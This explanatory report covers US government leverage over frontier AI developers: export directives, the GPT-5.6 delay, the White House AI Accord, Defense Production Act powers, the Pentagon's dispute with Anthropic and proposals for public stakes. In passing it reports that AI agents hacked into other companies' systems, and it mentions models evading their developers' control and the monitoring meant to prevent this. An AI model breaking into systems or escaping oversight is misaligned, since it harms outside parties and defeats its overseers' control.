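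Anthropic gave the government more than a software fix. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), it agreed to report security risks and to work with officials on how it releases current and future models, and Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises. Anthropic also offered earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. Commerce therefore used a control on two existing models to gain influence over models Anthropic had not yet built.

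### GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

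OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*. The first users were about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over that list. Reuters wrote only that OpenAI had shared the partners' details with the authorities. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model, which would have given officials a veto over individual customers.

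Commerce had used export law against Anthropic, but the reports on GPT-5.6 describe only a request. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since its main rival's newest models had been offline for almost two weeks. The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible.

The White House cleared GPT-5.6 for launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report that Holmberg (2026) cites in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The model reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after OpenAI announced the delay. Officials had not yet finished the review framework,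 so they and OpenAI had to work out the terms as they went along.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the administration turned to the companies' own safety controls. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

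The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent the models from breaking into computer systems. Each company is to have an internal team that checks whether these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply with the Accord.

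The Accord had no timetable until officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for xAI. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to set up their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

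The Super Intelligence Force (SIF), a task force led by Jay Clayton that Trump announced on 4 October, represented the government at that meeting. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as an interagency body led by senior officials, who are to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The SIF has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's final deadline. The report could be the first official account of whether the companies kept their promises.

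A December 2025 presidential order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force does not review models, but if it defeats state rules on frontier developers and Congress does not replace them, oversight will depend more on federal reviews that companies can decline.

### How voluntary is the review?

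The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the June order as "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and Kessler's testimony shows why the words "in form" are needed. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that skips the review can still launch, but it risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. The order does not prevent such letters, because it leaves the departments' existing legal powers intact.

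Developers can also lose government business. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and Trump and Hegseth set out a six-month phase-out of its tools across the government. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The dispute concerned military use, not pre-release testing, but any developer considering refusing a federal request would take it into account. Government business may become more valuable. On 5 June Trump signed a second directive, which Buntz describes as a framework for getting the most advanced AI systems to soldiers and intelligence staff while ensuring responsible use.

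Cooperating with the government doesn't protect a company from restrictions either. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but Commerce restricted the model anyway. If a company can submit a model, pass the tests and still have the model restricted three days after release, it has less reason to submit the next one. The government could fix this by committing to a standard that companies can meet, but they will find it difficult to meet while it is secret.

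Secrecy is also the critics' main complaint. Only a handful of companies attended the August briefing, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials largely left out open-source developers, who publish their weights for anyone to download. Early review matters most for these developers because nobody can recall published weights. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to release the framework, as does the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. There is a fair case for keeping the test questions classified, since developers could train their models to do well on them and attackers could learn from them, but these risks don't justify hiding the deadlines, the grounds for an objection or the way to appeal.

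Some members of Congress object more to how improvised the process is. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily improve national security.

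Supporters like that the system places few demands on developers. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point". Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI's national security expertise complements the company's own testing, and Altman called the review of Astra "productive". A voluntary system is also quicker to change than a statute, which is useful because tests can become too easy within months. But the praise comes largely from firms that were involved, and they benefit if smaller rivals find the process harder to follow.

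So far, the government has shown that it can delay a large American company's launch by weeks and influence who gets the model first. It has much less say over what happens before a company submits a model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, in some cases during the developers' own tests. A review before release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm. The Accord addresses such harm, but it relies on controls that the companies design and auditors that they choose.

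## What can the government legally compel AI companies to do?

Companies take part in the voluntary review of new models partly because they know what officials could do without their consent. Existing law lets the government restrict foreign access to a model, refuse to buy from a company, and require suppliers to fill government orders first. No statute clearly lets the president make a company train a particular model, hand over its weights, or merge with a rival.

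### The Defense Production Act, power by power

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) early in the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept a government contract and perform it before its other work. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to get weapons parts. An AI company that already sells access to its models would have to serve the government first whenever it ran short of computing capacity, and a cloud company would have to do the same with the chips it rents out. Willful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

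The priority power has gaps that matter for frontier AI. The statute exempts employment contracts, so the government can't use it to draft researchers. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it doesn't supply. A company could therefore object to an order for a model it has never built. It could also object to an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years, which might include unreleased models. Commerce can override these exceptions, but no court has ruled on how far it could go with an AI company.

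Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. A priority rating moves one contract forward, whereas an allocation order can set aside a share of a supplier's output or specify which customers may have it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in April 2020 to keep masks and medical gloves in the country. Before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting that market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes these findings from the statute but treats them as a condition of any use of Title I.

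Title III lets the president lend companies money, guarantee their loans, subsidise production or promise to buy what a new plant makes, but companies can refuse these offers. In April 2026 Trump used it to expand the supply of natural gas, and he could do the same for chip factories or data centres. Some of this spending normally needs an Act of Congress once it passes $50 million, but the president can waive many of the restrictions. Trump waived statutory requirements when he used Title III for petroleum, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

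Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand records and testimony when it needs them to administer the Act. President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs relied on this power. Critics doubted that a power for surveying industrial capacity also covered regular reports on AI models, but no court ruled on the question while the rule was in force. A later president could issue a similar rule without new legislation.

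Title VII also lets competitors make agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Trump invoked this provision for munitions in June 2026. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy wanted companies' "collective wisdom" on supply problems. AI developers could use such an agreement to share findings about attacks on their systems, or even to pool computing power, if the attorney general found that no arrangement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. Such an agreement is the closest legal fit for the "voluntary" merger that Aschenbrenner predicts, but any company could refuse to join.

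Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately renewed it for months at a time. These provisions lapsed in October 2025. In November Congress extended them to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and a defence bill then extended them to September, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A stopgap spending law extended them again. Trump signed it on 2 September, and its temporary funding ends on 11 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. In a Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of the law, dated 2 August, the provisions next to the DPA extension run to the same date. The compulsory powers therefore probably expire then unless Congress acts again. The provisions on voluntary agreements and the one that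 protects companies from lawsuits when they obey a DPA order have no expiry date.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and narrow Title I by letting the president use the priorities power only during a national emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The new condition is weaker than it looks, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are already in force. It would do little to satisfy Grabow (2026), whose essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" until the Act became a general tool of economic intervention.

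### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to run its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "all lawful use", and talks broke down over that phrase, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

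Hegseth's threat to use the DPA could have meant several different orders. The plain words of Title I would have supported an order for the Claude models that Anthropic already sold, on the existing terms. An order for the same models without the two restrictions would have been harder to defend, because Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were part of its regular terms of sale. Anthropic had also trained Claude not to perform certain tasks. Its engineers might have had to retrain the model to remove those limits, and Title I is much better suited to speeding up delivery of a product than to redesigning it.

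The government could have replied that Title I lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Courts often defer to presidents on such judgements. The closest precedent helps neither side much. In 2016 the FBI used a different law to seek an order that Apple write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but it dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

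The administration decided to stop using Claude instead of forcing Anthropic to supply it. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It is difficult to argue both that a model is so essential that its maker must supply it and that it is so risky that the military must stop using it. The Pentagon seems to have been looking for a threat that would make Anthropic sign.

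The government relied on two procurement statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In the spring, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pause the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, but a California court blocked a broader ban on it. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that other agencies could still use Claude at that stage.

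The final rulings also split. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation made under a statute that defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". It found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it.

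Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, whatever the company's motives. Judge Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it. Her reading seems more natural for a law about sabotage, although one of the listed acts, "extract data", need not be hostile, which gives the majority some support. The majority's interpretation is very broad. National Law Review points out that ordinary software updates could count as manipulation, and that a supplier able to cut off a customer for not paying its bills could count as a risk.

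The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public advocacy of AI safety. The judges were not persuaded that the designation had branded Anthropic as a threat, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic a week later. They called the process a sham because Hegseth had announced the result four days before he made the formal finding (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They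 also warned that developers would be reluctant to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's suit, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. The Pentagon's ban remains in force for now.

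Neither court had to decide whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. The rulings concern the government's power to stop buying a product and to bar contractors from using it in their work. A company can survive that if it has enough other customers, as Anthropic evidently did. A smaller developer that relied on military contracts would be under much more pressure to drop its restrictions.

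### Export controls, emergency powers and secrecy

Export controls have been the government's quickest way to interrupt a model's release. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known use of these controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, so a business that had built Fable into its own software might have had to bar its foreign employees from using that software, even if none of them had an Anthropic account.

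Commerce can require a licence before a company gives foreigners controlled technology. It cannot use export law to choose what the company trains next, collect a copy of the weights, or forbid sales to Americans, although the June directive cut Americans off in practice. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, but that case is hard to win while a product is offline. This helps explain how a directive with a doubtful legal basis could produce concessions within weeks. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations. But he told MeriTalk (*Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*)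 that this decision did not meet the standard of a clear, rules-based process.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden used the Act in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and a president could use it to stop a developer from renting computing power to a foreign laboratory. The Act is poorly suited to directing an American company's work at home. Its power to confiscate covers only foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs, so presidents can no longer assume that courts will interpret it broadly.

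Secrecy law covers even less of what private laboratories do. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if publication would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can claim compensation. But the process usually starts with a patent application, and AI companies tend to keep their training methods as trade secrets rather than patent them, so officials often have no application to act on.

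The government also can't simply classify weights that a company trained with its own money, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It could classify the results of work done under a government contract, but the company would have agreed to that secrecy by accepting the contract. Although the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons information even when a private person produces it, Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI.

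### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the president needed authority from the Constitution or Congress to seize the mills and had it from neither.

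Lawyers now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He argued that a president is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, on uncertain ground when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

At the time, Title II of the DPA let the government requisition property, but Truman's lawyers considered its procedures too slow for the crisis and did not use them. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, so a president who used today's DPA to take over an AI company would be claiming a power the act no longer contains. Some other seizure laws remain in force. The Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, and a military procurement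 law grants a similar power when the country is at war or war is imminent. Congress wrote both laws for factories and materials. Government lawyers might apply them to a data centre, but would struggle to apply them to a research organisation.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, even if the seizure is lawful. This requirement does not normally prevent the taking, and courts rarely block one in advance if the owner can sue for the money afterwards. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had to compensate a mine owner after running the mine during the Second World War. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property too, so an AI company would have a good claim to compensation if officials demanded its weights.

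Justice Douglas connected the two barriers in *Youngstown*, reasoning that a seizure obliges the government to pay and only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can authorise the seizure. No majority adopted his argument, but it has practical force here. The fair market value of Anthropic alone could approach the $900 billion that the D.C. Circuit mentioned, and no president could find that much in an existing budget.

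### An order for most of the country's advanced chips

If a president wanted to give a Pentagon-run AI project most of the advanced chips available in the United States for two years, lawyers would have to treat new chips, installed chips and rival training runs separately.

New chips are the easiest thing for the government to compel companies to supply. The Pentagon could place top-rated orders with Nvidia, which would have to fill them before orders from Microsoft or Google. Nvidia already sells these chips, so it could not refuse on the grounds that it doesn't supply them. But the Pentagon would need money from elsewhere to buy them, because Title I of the Defense Production Act provides none. The order would also not directly bind TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so it could more easily change who received the chips than speed up their manufacture.

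The president would need an allocation order and the findings on scarcity and hardship to reserve most of Nvidia's output, including chips the Pentagon had not ordered. Scarcity would be easy to show during a chip shortage. Opponents could reply that an experimental AI project is not a defence need, or that the Pentagon could rent what it lacked. Judges would probably defer to the president on the facts, but such a large peacetime allocation has no close modern precedent. The time limit might also change. A House Rules Committee (2026) amendment text from June would cap control of a material's general civilian distribution at one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. If Congress enacted that cap, a two-year order would end about six months early even with the full extension.

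Cloud companies that lost their place in the queue would probably get no compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a customer lost a valuable contract for some of that steel. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, and owed the customer nothing.

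Chips already running in data centres raise harder problems. A cloud company sells computing time, so a priority order for that time would resemble an ordinary defence purchase. The Defense Production Act's definition of "facilities" also covers buildings and services connected with their use, so the government could argue from the text that it may allocate part of a data centre. If officials took over the building or ran it themselves, the owner could argue that this was effectively a seizure. The government would then need authority under one of the surviving seizure statutes or a new law, and it would have to compensate the owner.

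The president might also want to forbid other developers from training frontier models on the chips they had left. Nothing in the DPA expressly allows this. The government could try to make such a ban a condition of an allocation order, but in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a new power of vast economic importance. A ban on private frontier development would probably fall under that rule.

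| Part of the plan | Legal basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Put Pentagon chip orders first | DPA priority contracts | Clear text, but Congress must supply the money |
| Reserve most new chips for one project | DPA allocation, with findings | Text exists, but the scale and purpose are open to challenge |
| Buy computing time ahead of other customers | DPA priority contracts | Fairly clear if the company already sells it |
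| Take over data centres | Old plant-seizure statutes | Contested, and owners would be due compensation |
| Ban rivals from training frontier models | None that is express | Congress would almost certainly have to act |
| Make researchers join the project | None, as the DPA exempts employment contracts | Congress would have to act, and constitutional challenges would follow |

Under existing law, a president could therefore keep new chips from rival developers for a while, provided Congress kept the Defense Production Act in force and funded the purchases. That could be enough to slow the rivals down, but it would not give the project their researchers, software or finished models.

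### Bills for new powers

The most detailed recent proposal for a government power to stop dangerous models came from Anthropic, which would itself be subject to that power. In October 2026, after Politico obtained a copy, the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

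Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine frontier developers and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results. An evaluator who found a listed type of imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. To have the model suspended, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Neither Commerce nor any other agency or official could independently halt a model's development, release or internal use.

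Unlike export law, the draft would give Commerce an explicit way to block a model on safety grounds, including for American users. But it would also take away much of the government's current leverage. Under the draft, Commerce would have had to go to court before issuing its June directive on Fable 5 and convince a judge that the ability Amazon's researchers demonstrated could soon cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is accurate, Commerce would probably have lost.

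Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and some were "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise it. The critics have a point about the word "imminent". A developer might find that a model can help make a pathogen long before anyone tries to use it that way, and by the time an attack was imminent, a court order could be too late. The court requirement is easier to defend. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and the Anthropic dispute gives good reason to have someone outside the administration check its evidence. Congress could still require a court order but set a lower threshold than "imminent".

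The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In return, developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Democrats have largely resisted federal laws that weaken state safeguards, while technology groups complain about different rules in each state.

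That resistance matters more now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. They have pledged intense oversight of the Pentagon's contracting and investments, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Once the new Congress meets in January, their committees will be able to demand documents about the Anthropic designation and question the officials responsible.

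The elections did not remove any of the president's existing powers. Trump can still veto bills, so a law restricting his use of the DPA or export controls would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But he will need Democratic votes for any new power he wants. This could first matter when the DPA comes up for renewal. If the outgoing Congress passes only another short extension, committees under Democratic chairs will draft the next long-term renewal, including any limits on an order for chips.

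## What would government ownership of shares in AI companies change?

The government uses export directives and priority orders to tell a company what it must do. Owning shares would give the government rights inside the company, and what it could do with those rights would depend on the type of share.

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of any dividend and to the gain if the price rises. It usually also carries a vote, mainly on who joins the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. A large investor can sometimes negotiate a board seat, which lets it see the company's plans and argue over them. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, even if the holder owns very little of the company. Companies can issue shares with only some of these rights, so a government could collect income without voting, or hold only a veto.

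### Intel and US Steel

On 22 August 2025, the chipmaker Intel signed a share agreement with the Commerce Department, according to a regulatory filing by Intel (2025). The government invested $8.9 billion at $20.47 a share and received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. It has no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, according to Chowdhry's *Intel* (2025). An investor who wanted to replace Intel's directors would therefore start with almost a tenth of the votes against them. A court filing described in Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* suggests that such a campaign would probably fail.

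The $8.9 billion was money Washington had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, much of it under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out that Commerce sped up the CHIPS payments and released Intel from most of its grant obligations. Taxpayers therefore gained shares but lost some of the assurance that Intel would build the factories. The deal has done very well as an investment. The stake was worth about $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

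The US Steel golden share is meant to give the government control over some of the company's decisions. The administration demanded it in 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel. According to Lawfare, the share reportedly gives the government a permanent say over moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting planned investment and relocating jobs.

A share with veto rights, like the one the government holds in US Steel, could let officials stop the sale of an AI developer to a foreign buyer or a transfer of its model weights overseas. It would be a poor tool for steering research, because officials could use the veto to stop a project but not to choose what researchers try next. The government would also need something to offer in exchange for the share. With US Steel, it could offer to approve a takeover it had the power to block, but no such takeover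 of OpenAI or Anthropic is pending.

Formal rights are only part of the government's influence. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes Intel board materials that came out in a shareholder lawsuit. According to these materials, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief was also advised that "rejection will have consequences", and that a friendly administration could help Intel, including with customers. This account is partial because the full meeting notes are still sealed. If it is accurate, the government had the most leverage over Intel before it owned any shares, because it controlled grants that had not yet been paid.

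Nvidia is a clearer case of influence without ownership. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, and the board reinstated him after Trump intervened, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government owned no Nvidia stock. It can also profit from the company without stock, since it already takes part of the revenue from Nvidia's permitted chip sales to China, as CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* notes.

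### The proposals for AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to households. White House officials had already been discussing a public stake with Altman for some time. Under the plan CNBC reported in June, OpenAI would donate the shares (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). A month later the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted every leading AI company to give 5 percent of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

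Trump supported the general idea on 5 June. He said that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he would probably meet "all the big" developers, which would include Anthropic. He did not set a percentage or say what rights the shares would carry. In October Anthropic announced an alternative that leaves the government out. It plans to commit 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund within the company, if stockholders approve. Boston 25 News reports that the fund will be a limited-liability company, which can spend money more freely than a charitable foundation and has to disclose less about its spending.

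Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own far more. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes his bill, whose text was released on 18 June. Companies in AI and related businesses with gross receipts of at least $200 million would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in newly issued stock. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and hand them over. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) notes that the bill would reach Nvidia, Tesla and Dell as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill would also make companies spin off their AI businesses, so Google would presumably have to separate its AI laboratory from its search engine.

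The idea of taking a stake in Nvidia is the newest and vaguest. Trump told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take one but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". White House officials then told Semafor to take the comments seriously, though nobody had raised the idea with Nvidia. The practical obstacle, according to the Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, is that Nvidia has no comparable federal grants to convert into shares. At a market value of $5 trillion, a 1 percent stake would cost $50 billion.

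| Proposal | Size | Instrument | Votes | Who benefits | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's idea | 5 percent of each leading developer | Donated shares | Not specified | Households, through a public fund | Talks reported, no deal announced |
| Sanders bill | 50 percent | New shares, paid as a tax | Full votes and board seats | Everyone in the country, plus public services | Not law |
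| Trump's June remarks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | "The American public" | No detailed plan |
| Nvidia stake | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Under discussion in the White House |
| Anthropic's own fund | 5 percent of Anthropic | Shares committed to a company fund | None for the government | Recipients the fund chooses | Announced in October, subject to stockholder approval |

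### What 5 percent of OpenAI would bring

OpenAI announced a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, which would make a 5 percent stake worth $42.6 billion, nearly five times what the government put into Intel. In November, Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a new funding round that would raise the stake's value to $62.5 billion. But The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no OpenAI statement confirming the round, so the March valuation is still the latest confirmed one.

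The government could not spend that sum immediately. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A company with losses that large is unlikely to pay dividends soon, so a public fund would have to sell shares to raise cash. Selling them would be easier after the stock market listing that OpenAI is expected to seek in 2027.

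If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, the stake would yield about $2.1 billion, or roughly $6 for each person in the United States. Sanders applies the same rate to a fund he estimates at nearly $7 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). That fund would pay about $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 per person. The monthly payment in Reason's headline would require twelve times as much. Sanders's estimate relies on current share prices, which would probably fall if investors expected to lose half of every large AI company.

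A 5 percent stake would also shrink as a share of the company whenever OpenAI issued new shares to raise money. If investors put in $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, including the new money, the stake would fall to about 4.9 percent. The Sanders bill deals with this by taxing later share issues too, which would keep the government's stake at half.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would give the government very little control over research. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company, so the government could not choose the board. Shareholders don't normally vote on which model to train or how much computing power to give safety work. Officials could negotiate a say in these decisions through a separate agreement, but a company could sign that agreement without giving up any shares. The government has already delayed one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, without owning any of the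 company.

Under the Sanders bill, the government would own half of a company, and a seven-member commission would vote its shares and appoint directors in proportion to its stake. The commission could block most decisions that needed a majority, including a budget for a large training run if the budget went to the board. But it would need support from at least one director it had not appointed to pass its own plans. This goes well beyond soft nationalisation. Existing shareholders would probably sue for compensation, although Sanders calls the transfer a tax.

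### Can an owner regulate and buy fairly?

In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. Suppose CAISI found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, and fixing it would delay the launch and cut the company's value by a tenth. At the March valuation, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, more than 400 times CAISI's annual budget. Nobody at CAISI would lose money personally, but the White House would have a reason to want the model approved quickly.

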